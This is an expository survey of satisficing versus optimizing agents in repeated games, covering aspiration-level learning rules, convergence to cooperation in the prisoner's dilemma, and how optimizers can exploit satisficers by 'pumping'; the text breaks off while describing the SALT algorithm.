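# Whether satisficing agents survive competition with optimizing agents in repeated games

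## Satisficing, optimizing and three meanings of survival

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer has a target payoff, called its aspiration level. It repeats its current action while its payoff meets the target, and tries something else when the payoff falls short. An optimizer looks for the action with the highest payoff. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all studied repeated games between the two. They ask whether the agents end up cooperating, whether the optimizer gains at the satisficer's expense, and whether satisficers can last in a population where agents with high payoffs spread and those with low payoffs disappear. The answers depend on the kind of satisficer, the kind of optimizer and what "last" means.

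### Simon's idea

The concept of satisficing comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, trace it to his 1947 work and two papers from 1955 and 1956. In the 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who has to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each action will lead to or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out these computations in choices of any complexity. A year later he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimize.

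Simon's running example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he may never get to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. This was Simon's reply to the objection that a rule calling both prices "satisfactory" ignores the difference between them. Working out the best acceptance price would take almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to offers until he gets one he can accept. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a good move rather than the best one, and cut roughly 10²⁴ possible sixteen-move continuations to fewer than 100.

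Simon also let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, which eventually makes some available option satisfactory. An agent can also respond to failure by searching more widely, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on searching rather than on lowering its aspiration level.

None of this shows that satisficers do well against optimizers. Simon distinguished how to behave sensibly within one's limits from how a better-equipped agent would behave. In a footnote he mentioned one more standard, "the survival value of its choice mechanism", but did not pursue it. His house seller's problem is also easier than a game in one respect, because the offers do not depend on the seller's rule. In a game, the other player can respond to the rule and may even exploit it.

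Satisficing is attractive in games because it requires players to know very little. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) compares it with models in which players learn by best response. A best responder must know its own payoff function, predict the opponent's next move from past moves, and calculate the reply with the highest payoff. A satisficer only has to notice what it just earned. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) studies artificial agents that know their own actions and see their own payoffs, but don't see the moves or payoffs of other agents and may not know that other agents exist. People can be in a similar position even when they have this information, because they may fail to process it, as *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) points out.

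### The aspiration rule

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, analyzed the rule on which much of the later work builds. In each round t the agent does the following:

1. It plays an action and receives a payoff r(t).
2. It compares r(t) with its current aspiration level A(t).
3. If r(t) is at least A(t), it will repeat the action. Otherwise it looks for another.
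4. It updates its aspiration level: A(t+1) = λA(t) + (1−λ)r(t), where λ lies between 0 and 1.

Versions differ mainly at step 3. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, a disappointed player switches with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) presents a rule for games with many actions, in which a disappointed player picks at random from all of them, including the one it just used.

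The formula at step 4 makes the aspiration level a weighted average of past payoffs in which recent ones count most. Each round, the aspiration level moves a fraction 1−λ of the way toward the latest payoff. If payoffs stay constant, it closes half the gap in one round when λ = 0.5 and in about 69 rounds when λ = 0.99. Updating slows as λ approaches 1, and at λ = 1 the aspiration level is fixed.

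Pradelski and Tarbush instead count an agent as satisficing if it plays one of its k best replies to what the others are doing, with k = 1 for an optimizer. This definition is useful in games with many actions, but in games with only two, including the best-studied game in this field, k = 2 allows either action.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) uses the payoffs below in its simulations. Each cell shows the payoff to the player choosing the row.

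| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 rather than 4, and if the other player defects, it earns 2 rather than 0. Defecting is therefore always the better choice for each player, yet two defectors get only 2 each, while two cooperators would get 4 each. If the players meet once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone. When the game repeats, each player can react to what the other did. The players must not know which round is the last, because if they did, constant defection would again be the equilibrium.

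Suppose two satisficers follow the aspiration rule with λ = 0.9 and a starting aspiration of 3, and each always switches actions when disappointed. Player 1 opens with defection and player 2 with cooperation.

| Round | Moves (1, 2) | Payoffs (1, 2) | Aspirations (1, 2) | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 3.00, 3.00 | player 1 |
| 2 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | 3.20, 2.70 | neither |
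| 3 | cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 3.08, 2.63 | both |
| 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 3.17, 2.77 | both |

From round 3 on, both players' payoffs meet their aspirations, which climb toward 4. The players reached cooperation without working out that it was a good idea. Player 2 defected because its payoff fell below its aspiration. That left player 1's payoff below its aspiration too, and both switched to cooperation at the same time.

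If λ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, player 2's aspiration drops to 1.5 after round 1, so the payoff of 2 in round 2 satisfies it. Player 1's aspiration has risen to 4, so it switches to cooperation while player 2 still defects, and gets 0. The two then take turns being exploited, with a round of mutual defection in between, and this cycle continues forever without some random disturbance. Each averages 2.25 per round instead of 4. Fast updating makes a player content with a bad result too soon, which is why the main convergence theorem, by Karandikar and colleagues, needs slow updating to guarantee that both players cooperate most of the time.

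If the aspiration level is fixed, the rule becomes simpler still. Tanabe and Masuda sort such players by where the aspiration A lies among the four payoffs:

- Below S, every payoff satisfies the player, and it repeats its opening move for ever.
- Between S and P, it switches only after being exploited.
- Between P and R, it stays after 5 or 4 and switches after 2 or 0.
- Between R and T, only successful exploitation satisfies it.
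- Above T, nothing does, and it switches every round.

The player with P < A < R follows win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. The strategy became famous when *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. Some papers use the name more broadly. *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1999) applies it to any strategy that repeats a move exactly when the payoff reached the aspiration level. The narrower use is the common one in the prisoner's dilemma. A player whose aspiration level changes can move from one of these bands to another, and so start or stop behaving like win-stay, lose-shift mid-game.

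Two such players who are cooperating are partly protected against the temptation to defect. If one of them defects, it gets 5, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both get 2 in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector earns 7 over the two rounds, instead of the 8 it would have earned by cooperating. Bendor and colleagues stress that this depends on the same two players staying together. If players drew a new partner from a large population every round, the defector would keep the gain, because it would have moved on before its victim reacted.

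### Three kinds of optimizer

"Optimizer" covers agents that behave very differently in the prisoner's dilemma. A **myopic best responder** predicts the opponent's next move and picks the reply with the highest payoff in that round. It defects every time, whatever it predicts, because defection is the better reply to either move.

A **learning optimizer** starts without such knowledge and improves with experience. Q-learning, a well-known method, keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others. No-regret methods are designed so that, in the long run, the learner does at least as well as its best single fixed action would have done against the opponent's actual moves. This comparison assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Against any given list of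 moves in the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection would have earned at least 1 more in every round in which the learner cooperated. A learner can therefore eliminate its regret only by cutting its share of cooperative rounds to almost nothing. Crandall and Goodrich argue more generally that no-regret algorithms tend to learn shortsighted strategies because they don't account for how other agents will react.

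A **forward-looking optimizer** knows the opponent's rule and plans ahead. Against win-stay, lose-shift with a fixed aspiration of 3, it gets 4 per round if it always cooperates. If it always defects, the satisficer alternates between the two moves, and the optimizer alternates between 5 and 2, an average of 3.5. No other plan beats steady cooperation, so the optimizer cooperates and both players get 4. The myopic best responder gets only 3.5. Foresight makes the optimizer a better partner here only because 2R is larger than T + P; if P were above 3, defecting would be the better plan. Foresight is more dangerous to a satisficer whose aspiration moves. An opponent who knows the rule can alternately raise the aspiration with good payoffs and cheat the satisficer while it searches, which Crandall and Goodrich call pumping.

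### Three meanings of survival

The weakest meaning of "survive" is earning at least one's maximin value, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma that value is 2, because a defector always gets at least 2 and a cooperator may get 0. Crandall and Goodrich call a learning algorithm secure if, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is no more than a small margin below this value against any opponent. They calculate the maximin value using only single actions. In some games a player could guarantee itself more by randomizing, so a stricter standard is possible.

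Survival can also mean that the satisficer earns at least as much as its opponent. An agent that averages 3 while its opponent averages 3.5 fails this test, even though it earns well above its maximin value. How much that matters depends on whether the two are competing for something beyond the payoffs themselves.

In evolutionary biology and in some market models, survival means keeping one's share of a population in which types that earn more become more common. A type's earnings then depend on everyone it meets, including its own type. Dziubinski and Roy (2007) built such a model, in which players in a coordination game choose between a "rational" rule and an "aspiring" rule based on which has recently done better. In one stable long-run outcome the rational rule dies out, and in the other both rules persist. A strategy that beats its opponents may still fail to survive in this sense.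 The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) describes a selfish strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that rewards its user but declines over time in an evolving population.

With the payoffs above, a strategy can survive in one sense and fail in another. Suppose 80 percent of a population plays win-stay, lose-shift with a fixed aspiration of 3, and the other 20 percent are myopic best responders, who always defect. Agents meet in random pairs, and each pair plays many rounds. Against a defector, a satisficer alternates between 0 and 2 and averages 1, which is below its maximin value of 2 and the defector's average of 3.5. (A satisficer with a moving aspiration would avoid this, because its aspiration would fall to 2 or less and it would settle on defection.) The defector always earns at least 2 and at least as much as its opponent. But satisficers mostly meet each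 other and earn 4, so their overall average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. The defectors average 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2, so their share shrinks. Satisficers therefore take over the population if they start with more than two thirds of it, even though they earn less than the defector in every match between the two. Below that share, defectors earn more on average and the satisficers die out.

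## What is proved when satisficers play each other

In the best-known theorem about satisficers, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that two satisficers playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma both cooperate most of the time in the long run, provided they update their aspirations slowly enough and rare random shocks disturb those aspirations. The result doesn't depend on the players' starting aspirations, and it also holds for some other games with two players and two actions each.

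The shocks, which economists call trembles, occasionally push a player's aspiration slightly up or down. Without them, any pair of actions can go on forever if each player's aspiration happens to equal its payoff, as Bendor and colleagues had pointed out in 1994. If two players defect and each has an aspiration of exactly 2, both are satisfied and neither changes its action. One player could even keep exploiting the other if the victim's aspiration had fallen to 0.

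### Why defection breaks down and cooperation recovers

In one example, two players are stuck in mutual defection, each with an aspiration of 2. They update their aspirations slowly, with λ = 0.99, and for simplicity they always switch actions when disappointed. A shock then raises player 1's aspiration to 2.3.

| Round | Moves (1, 2) | Payoffs (1, 2) | Aspirations (1, 2) | Who is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
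| 1 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2.30, 2.00 | player 1 |
| 2 | cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.30, 2.00 | player 1 |
| 3 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2.27, 2.03 | both |
| 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 2.27, 2.03 | neither |

Player 1's experiment in round 2 fails, but it gives player 2 a payoff of 5, which raises player 2's aspiration slightly. A payoff of 2 is then no longer good enough for either player. Both switch to cooperation, which gives each a payoff above its aspiration. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, a disappointed player switches only with some probability, so one player may switch alone many times before both switch together. A shock that lowers an aspiration has no lasting effect here, because the player is still satisfied and its aspiration drifts back up.

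Mutual cooperation can be disturbed too, but the players return to it. Suppose both are cooperating with aspirations of 4 and a shock raises player 1's aspiration to 4.3. Player 1 tries defection, and after one round of mutual defection both go back to cooperating, just as two win-stay, lose-shift players would. Player 1 is still not satisfied with 4, so the same three rounds repeat. But player 1's payoffs over the cycle are 5, 2 and 4, an average of only 3.67, so its aspiration falls. After 63 rounds it is below 4, and cooperation resumes and lasts until the next shock. By then player 2's aspiration has dropped to about 3.06, which is still well above the mutual defection payoff of 2, so player 2 never settles for mutual defection.

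Slow updating matters for that last condition. With λ = 0.5, a single round of exploitation cuts player 2's aspiration from 4 to 2. Mutual defection then satisfies player 2, and the pair falls into the cycle of alternating exploitation described earlier. To avoid this, both players' aspirations have to stay above 2 until they return to cooperation.

### When mutual defection lasts

*Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) studies a slightly different model and reaches a less encouraging result. Two players play the game many times with fixed aspirations, then adjust those aspirations toward the average payoff each received and start another long block of play. A payoff above a player's aspiration makes the player more likely to repeat the action, and a payoff below it leads the player to try other actions. Small random disturbances also affect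 the players' inclinations to choose each action.

The theorem concerns steady states in which each player sticks to one action. Each player must get at least its maximin value there, and the pair of actions must be one of the following:

- Pareto-efficient, which means that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other.
- A protected Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of actions where either player would lose by changing alone, and where such a change could not hurt the other player.

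Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a protected Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers its own payoff from 2 to 0 and raises its partner's from 2 to 5. Mutual defection is therefore a steady state, as is mutual cooperation, and the players' starting aspirations help determine which one they reach.

Whether two satisficers move from mutual defection to cooperation can depend on whether their aspirations change during play. Suppose two defectors have aspirations of 2, the payoff from mutual defection, and player 1 cooperates once by accident. If aspirations are fixed, player 1 is dissatisfied with its payoff of 0 and returns to defecting, player 2 is satisfied, and both keep defecting. If aspirations move with λ = 0.99, player 2's payoff of 5 raises its aspiration to 2.03. Mutual defection then disappoints player 2, so it cooperates, which gives player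 1 a payoff of 5. After four rounds both aspirations are just above 2, and both players switch to cooperation in the fifth.

The two theorems are closer than they look, though. In this example, escaping mutual defection depends on player 2 reacting to a shortfall of 0.03. If the chance of switching grows with the shortfall, as Karandikar and colleagues assume, a player with such a small shortfall may not switch for a long time. Mutual defection could easily persist for a few hundred rounds in both models.

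The long-run outcome can also depend on how random shocks disturb aspirations. Napel (2002) studied satisficers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Depending on the shocks, the long-run outcome can be an equal split, an unequal split or, most often, some of each.

### Which other outcomes can last

Many bad equilibria are not protected. In the stag hunt, two players can each join a joint hunt or hunt alone. In a common version, each gets 4 if they hunt together and 3 if both hunt alone. If only one joins the joint hunt, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both hunting alone is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching. But if one switches anyway, the other's payoff drops from 3 to 2, and that player becomes dissatisfied and starts trying other actions. Only the joint hunt meets the conditions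 for a steady state.

The same logic leads to collusion in markets. Bendor and colleagues reported in 1998 that when firms without capacity limits compete on quantity or price, maximal collusion is the only stable outcome in which firms stick to one action. For example, if two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output, each produces 4 units and earns 16 in the Nash equilibrium. If one firm raises its output to 5, its own profit falls to 15 and its rival's falls to 12. The rival is now dissatisfied and experiments, so the equilibrium is not stable. If both produce 3 units, each earns 18, the most they can earn with equal shares. The firms don't have to communicate or even know that they have a competitor. This outcome is efficient only for the firms, because customers pay 6 per unit instead of 4.

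Other applications in the same work follow this pattern. In a class of collective action games with several levels of effort, the only stable outcomes are full effort by everyone and the lowest effort by everyone. When two parties compete for votes, both end up with the median voter's favorite policy.

Their 1994 paper also ruled out many inefficient average payoffs. Two players who take turns exploiting each other, with mutual defection in between, average 2.25 each. For this to be a long-run equilibrium, their aspirations would have to equal that average. But with aspirations fixed at 2.25, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so they would end up cooperating and earning 4 each, which contradicts the assumption that they average 2.25. This makes satisficers easier to predict than patient, forward-looking players, for whom the folk theorems show that almost any average above the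 players' guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium.

Cooperation is easiest to prove in games of mutual interest, where one outcome is best for both players. Pazgal's *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* shows that when two players have two actions each, satisficers reach that outcome with probability close to one. The result does not rely on random shocks. However, players in these games have no temptation to exploit a partner, so we can infer little from them about the prisoner's dilemma.

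### Cooperation by coincidence

All this leaves open how long players take to find cooperation. Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, simulated players who choose actions at random and adjust the probabilities after each round. If p is the probability of the action a player has just used, the update is:

- after a satisfying payoff, p rises to p + (1−p)·l·s
- after a disappointing payoff, p falls to p − p·l·s

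Here l is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and s is the gap between payoff and aspiration divided by the largest gap possible in the game.

Suppose both players have a fixed aspiration of 3. On average, their probabilities of cooperating drift toward one third. Above that level, exploitation makes them defect more, and below it, the poor results of mutual defection make them cooperate more. But a lucky run of mutual cooperation can move them away from this level for good, because each cooperative round makes the next one more likely, until both players cooperate practically all the time. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion.

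It works only if the aspiration lies between P and R, here 2 and 4. If it is above 4, even mutual cooperation is disappointing. If it is below 2, mutual defection is also satisfying, and in the simulations it attracted players more strongly than cooperation did. Bendor and colleagues proved in 1994 that, within this range, two players with fixed aspirations and no shocks eventually cooperate forever.

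Players can take a very long time to settle into cooperation. If both start by cooperating a third of the time, the chance that they both cooperate in every round from then on is about 1 in 200 when the learning rate l is 1, about 1 in 30,000 when l = 0.5, and less than one in a billion billion when l = 0.1. Players who learn slowly need a much longer streak of luck before cooperation becomes a habit. So players should adjust their choices quickly, even though their aspirations should change slowly.

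The same theorem shows that cooperation can fail when aspirations differ. If player 1 has a fixed aspiration of 1 and player 2 has one of 3, both may still end up cooperating forever, but player 1 may instead end up defecting forever. Defecting satisfies player 1 whatever player 2 does, while player 2 keeps switching because neither of its actions ever meets its aspiration.

Macy and Flache also tried aspirations that adapt to experience, and found that these did not move into the favorable range. The apparent conflict with the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues arises because the two rules treat satisfied players differently. Under the theorem's rule, a satisfied player always repeats its action, so cooperation can hold once both players are satisfied with it. Under Macy and Flache's probabilistic rule, a player's aspiration may reach 4 while the player still cooperates only 90 percent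 of the time. From then on, a payoff of 4 no longer strengthens cooperation, but an occasional defection that earns 5 still strengthens defection.

### More players and different learning speeds

*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) extended the approach to any number of players and actions. The players start with high aspirations, lower them gradually, and choose at random whenever they are dissatisfied. The aim is a nearly efficient outcome, meaning that no alternative would raise every player's payoff by more than a small margin ε.

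The proof relies on aspirations falling slowly. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. An aspiration can fall by at most (1−λ)D per round, so as aspirations come down, only nearly efficient outcomes can satisfy everyone for at least ε/((1−λ)D) rounds. If n players with m actions each are all choosing at random, they hit a particular combination of actions with probability 1/mⁿ per round. A large enough λ therefore gives them enough rounds to be very likely to hit an efficient combination.

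Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 5, the margin ε is 1, and the players should succeed with 99 percent probability. Two players with two actions each need a λ of about 0.9875, which gives them 16 attempts. Ten such players have 1,024 combinations to search and need a λ of about 0.99996. These are worst-case figures, and much faster updating was enough in a simulated game of chicken, but the required λ still approaches 1 exponentially as players are added. Crandall and Goodrich also analyzed a version in which occasional shocks raise players' aspirations and make them search again. Their worst-case formula allows about 130 rounds for aspirations to come down after a shock in the two-player example, and about 38,000 with ten players. Shocks must therefore be very rare, or the players would spend most of their time searching, but rarer shocks leave players stuck in a bad outcome for longer.

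The guarantee doesn't hold for every game. It can fail if one player has an action that gives a fairly good payoff whatever the others do, because that player may settle for it before the group has found anything better. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem.

These proofs also assume that everyone updates slowly, and in the calculations all players share the same λ. Different speeds can change who benefits. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but disagree about where. One outcome pays them 4 and 3, another pays them 3 and 4, and failing to coordinate pays both 1 or 2. Crandall and Goodrich found that two copies of their algorithm settled on each of the good outcomes half the time. Now suppose both players start with aspirations of 5, but one is fast, with λ = 0.9, and the other is slow, with λ = 0.99. After about 15 rounds of random play, the fast player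 will accept 3. The slow player will accept 4 from about round 50, but won't accept 3 until about round 160. Between those rounds, only the slow player's preferred outcome satisfies both, and they will almost certainly find it in that time. Lowering one's aspirations slowly is therefore an advantage in bargaining, at least against another satisficer.

*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) corrects the model of Karandikar and colleagues and extends it to more than two players. It proves that, in games where the players' interests broadly agree, players can spend as much of their time as desired in an efficient outcome if aspirations adjust slowly enough. One example is a communication network whose members all benefit from being connected using as few resources as possible. The main condition is that the desired outcomes must be at least as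 good for every player as all the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4.

### Noisy payoffs

In most of these models, the same actions always produce the same payoffs. Random variation in payoffs can disrupt cooperation when a satisficer's aspiration tracks its average payoff. Suppose two cooperators receive random payoffs between 3.9 and 4.1. Their aspirations settle near 4, so about half of their payoffs fall short, and each shortfall may set off a defection. These shortfalls act as frequent shocks, whereas the models assume that shocks are rare.

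*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) proposes a rule that tolerates small amounts of noise in payoffs. Each player has a probability for every action and usually chooses according to these probabilities, but occasionally ignores them and picks at random. The chosen action then becomes more likely, and the increase is larger if the payoff meets the player's aspiration. Because each round changes the probabilities only slightly, random variation in payoffs mostly averages out.

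Chasparis proved that players who follow this rule settle on Nash equilibria in which each player sticks to a single action. The proof holds for any number of players, as long as payoffs are positive, noise and step sizes are small, and players who improve their own payoffs one at a time can always reach such an equilibrium. Any player who leaves the equilibrium while the others stay must also do worse. The prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions once 1 is added to every payoff. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so these players end up there.

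They fail to cooperate because a disappointed player doesn't switch actions. Under this rule, even a bad payoff makes the chosen action a little more likely. A player that has learned to cooperate all the time keeps cooperating while its partner exploits it, until a random choice makes it defect. Meanwhile, the partner learns that defection brings a higher payoff. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, the victim quickly switches to defection, which takes away the exploiter's gain. Cooperation therefore depends as much on how a player responds to missing its aspiration level as on having one.

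The aspiration does help when the best outcome is also an equilibrium. Chasparis simulated a stag hunt, in which hunting together pays more but hunting alone is safer. Learners without aspirations rarely hunted together. With the aspiration rule, the share of joint hunts approached 100 percent as the simulations got longer. Smaller learning steps make the final behavior steadier, but learners take longer to reach it, and Chasparis warned that the delay might be prohibitive in engineering applications.

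### Settling for one of the best replies

In Pradelski and Tarbush's definition, a player satisfices by choosing one of its k best replies. They study whether a stable combination of actions exists. As the number of players grows, the share of all possible games with no Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays a single action approaches about 37 percent. But almost all games have a stable combination if one player may use either its best or second-best reply and everyone else uses their best.

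Pradelski and Tarbush also proved that players can find such outcomes by a simple process. If each player keeps choosing one of its top k replies to the others' current choices, with k at least 2, play settles down in almost all large games. The exceptions include games they constructed in which every combination of choices leaves at least one player using its worst possible reply.

This result requires more of the players than the aspiration rule does. They must see what the others are doing and be able to rank their own replies, although they don't need to know by how much one reply beats another. The result also guarantees less, since a stable outcome may be poor for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players cannot both cooperate if even one of them must choose its best reply.

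## What is proved when a satisficer faces an optimizer

A patient optimizer that knows it is playing against win-stay, lose-shift does best by cooperating if 2R > T + P. The payoffs used so far meet this condition, and steady cooperation earns the optimizer 4 per round, compared with 3.5 from constant defection.

Constant defection is the only serious alternative because the optimizer faces only two situations. If the satisficer is about to cooperate, the optimizer can cooperate and be in the same position next round, or defect and make the satisficer defect next. If the satisficer is about to defect, the optimizer should also defect, which sends the disappointed satisficer back to cooperating. Cooperating instead would earn the optimizer 0 and the satisficer 5, so the satisficer would keep defecting.

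An impatient optimizer may still prefer to defect. Suppose it values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. Defecting once and then restoring cooperation earns 5 + 2δ over two rounds, while cooperating in both earns 4 + 4δ. Cooperation is at least as good if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 here. We can also read δ as the probability that the game continues for another round. At 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average, so the optimizer doesn't need much patience.

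This result depends on the payoffs and on how the satisficer searches. Another common version of the prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In that version, 2R and T + P are both 6, so the threshold is 1 and an optimizer that discounts the future at all will defect. If the satisficer picks an action at random after a disappointment, it may keep cooperating with an optimizer that has just cheated it. That makes cheating more attractive and, with the original payoffs, raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3.

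### A moving aspiration against a constant defector

If the optimizer defects anyway, a moving aspiration eventually protects the satisficer. The table shows how long this takes for a satisficer that starts with an aspiration of 4, opens with cooperation and always switches actions when its payoff falls below its aspiration.

| λ | Defects for good from round | Rounds of being cheated | Total loss compared with defecting from the start |
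|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 110 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.999 | 1,100 | 550 | 1,100 |

Slow updating helped two satisficers to cooperate, but here it lowers the satisficer's payoff. The loss is temporary, so it disappears from the long-run average, but many games end before that happens. In a game of 100 rounds, the satisficer with λ = 0.99 is still searching at the end and averages a payoff of only 1.

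The defector also loses, because once the satisficer has settled on defection, the defector gets 2 per round instead of the 4 it would have earned from cooperation.

### When exploitation pays

If T rises to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, 2R is 8 and T + P is 9, so the condition for cooperation fails. An optimizer that always defects then earns 4.5 per round against a satisficer with a fixed aspiration of 3.

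Against a moving aspiration, constant defection would still end in mutual defection and a payoff of 2. The optimizer can do much better by repeating a cycle of three rounds:

| Round of the cycle | Moves (optimizer, satisficer) | Payoffs (optimizer, satisficer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 |
| 2 | defect, cooperate | 7, 0 |
| 3 | defect, defect | 2, 2 |

The optimizer averages about 4.33 and the satisficer about 2. The cooperative round raises the satisficer's aspiration by roughly as much as the other two rounds together lower it. As long as the aspiration stays above 2, mutual defection disappoints the satisficer, so it returns to cooperation and the optimizer can cheat it again. With λ = 0.99, the aspiration falls slightly each cycle, so the optimizer has to add an extra cooperative round about every 135 rounds.

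The satisficer's average payoff stays near 2 because of how its aspiration adjusts. The aspiration always moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest payoff, so over a long game the average aspiration and the average payoff must be equal. An optimizer that wants to keep the aspiration above 2 therefore has to let the satisficer earn about 2. The optimizer can use the same cycle when T = 5, but it earns only 3.67, less than the 4 it gets from cooperating.

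A satisficer in this position earns its maximin value, so it survives in the weakest of the three senses. Its opponent earns more than twice as much, so the satisficer could die out if the two are competing for a share of a population.

### Pumping

This cycle is an example of pumping. Crandall and Goodrich analyzed pumping for the version of the aspiration rule in which a disappointed player picks at random from all its actions, which they call the S-algorithm. They first proved that, against an opponent that always plays the same action, the S-algorithm is very likely to end up with at least its maximin value if its aspiration starts at or above that value and moves slowly. As the aspiration falls, it passes through a range in which the maximin action is certain to satisfy the player and worse outcomes do not. The slower the aspiration moves, the more chances the player has to find a suitable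 action before the aspiration falls below that range.

An opponent that varies its play can break this guarantee. Crandall and Goodrich illustrated the method with a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. The table shows the satisficer's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisficer plays A** | 4 | −9 |
| **Satisficer plays B** | 3 | 2 |

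The satisficer can guarantee itself 2 by always playing B. In their demonstration, the opponent knows the satisficer's aspiration and even sees which action it is about to play. It proceeds as follows:

1. While the satisficer is content with B, the opponent plays a. The satisficer gets 3 per round, and its aspiration rises above 2.
2. The opponent switches to b. B now pays only 2, so the satisficer starts searching.
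3. When the search leads it to A, the opponent plays b again and the satisficer loses 9.
4. The loss pulls the aspiration below 2. The satisficer becomes content with B again, and the opponent returns to step 1.

How many points the opponent gives up in step 1 depends on λ. Suppose the aspiration is just above 2 and the satisficer tries A once. The loss lowers the aspiration to about 0.9 if λ = 0.9, and to about 1.89 if λ = 0.99. The opponent must then give the satisficer 3 for seven or eight rounds if λ = 0.9, or ten or eleven if λ = 0.99, before a payoff of 2 falls below the aspiration again. It gives up 1 point in each of those rounds, after gaining 11 from the satisficer's mistake, so it nets 3 or 4 points per cycle when λ = 0.9 and at most 1 when λ = 0.99. In the simulations too, the satisficer's average approached 2 as λ approached 1.

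A second game shows that slow updating is still not a complete defense. This game has an extra action, C, which is slightly worse than B whatever the opponent does.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisficer plays A** | −9 | 4 |
| **Satisficer plays B** | 3 | 2 |
| **Satisficer plays C** | 1.8 | 1 |

If the aspiration falls to 1.8, the satisficer may try C, and an opponent that keeps playing a can hold it there permanently. At λ = 0.99, two losses of 9 in a row are enough to push the aspiration from 2 to below 1.8. At λ = 0.999, it takes about 19 in a row before the satisficer tries B. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any one cycle, but it will happen eventually if the opponent keeps pumping. The satisficer then earns 0.2 less than its maximin value in every remaining round.

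An opponent doesn't need this much knowledge to hold the satisficer below 2. Crandall and Goodrich also let the satisficer play this second game against WoLF-PHC, a relative of Q-learning that can learn to randomize and adapts faster when it is doing badly. WoLF-PHC knew nothing about the satisficer's rule and saw only its own payoffs, but at λ = 0.99 it learned to do the same.

WoLF-PHC exploited the satisficer by randomizing between its two actions, which has much the same effect as deliberate pumping. B then yields sometimes 3 and sometimes 2, so the aspiration of a satisficer that sticks with B settles between the two, and every payoff of 2 sets off a new search. An optimizer can therefore exploit a satisficer without a model of how it learns. At λ = 0.999, however, the satisficer escaped and earned more than 2, although Crandall and Goodrich thought WoLF-PHC might exploit it there too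 with different settings.

### A satisficer that remembers being cheated

Pumping works because an aspiration level tracks recent payoffs and forgets old losses. Crandall and Goodrich's remedy is SALT, short for "S-algorithm with Learned Trembles". Trembles are the random shocks to aspirations from the previous section, but SALT learns from experience when to apply them and how large they should be. It works like this:

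1. The agent plays at random for a while to estimate its maximin action, its maximin value and the highest payoff available. It keeps correcting these estimates later.
2. It sets its aspiration just above the highest payoff it has seen and follows the S-algorithm.
3. From time to time it resets its aspiration. It records the average payoff it earned between one reset and the next, together with the aspiration it started from.
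4. It chooses each new aspiration mostly from those that have been followed by high average payoffs.
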